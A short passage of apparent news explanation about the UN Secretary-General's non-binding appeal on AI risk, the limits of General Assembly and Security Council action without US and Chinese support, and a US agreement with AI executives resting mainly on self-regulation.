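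His appeal is not binding. The General Assembly could adopt a framework without American or Chinese support, but it could not force either country to follow it. The Security Council could impose binding rules only if neither country vetoed them. President Trump has played down the risk, according to CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026), and the agreement he reached with AI executives in September relies mainly on self-regulation.

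Guterres leaves office at the end of December, about eleven months before his deadline.
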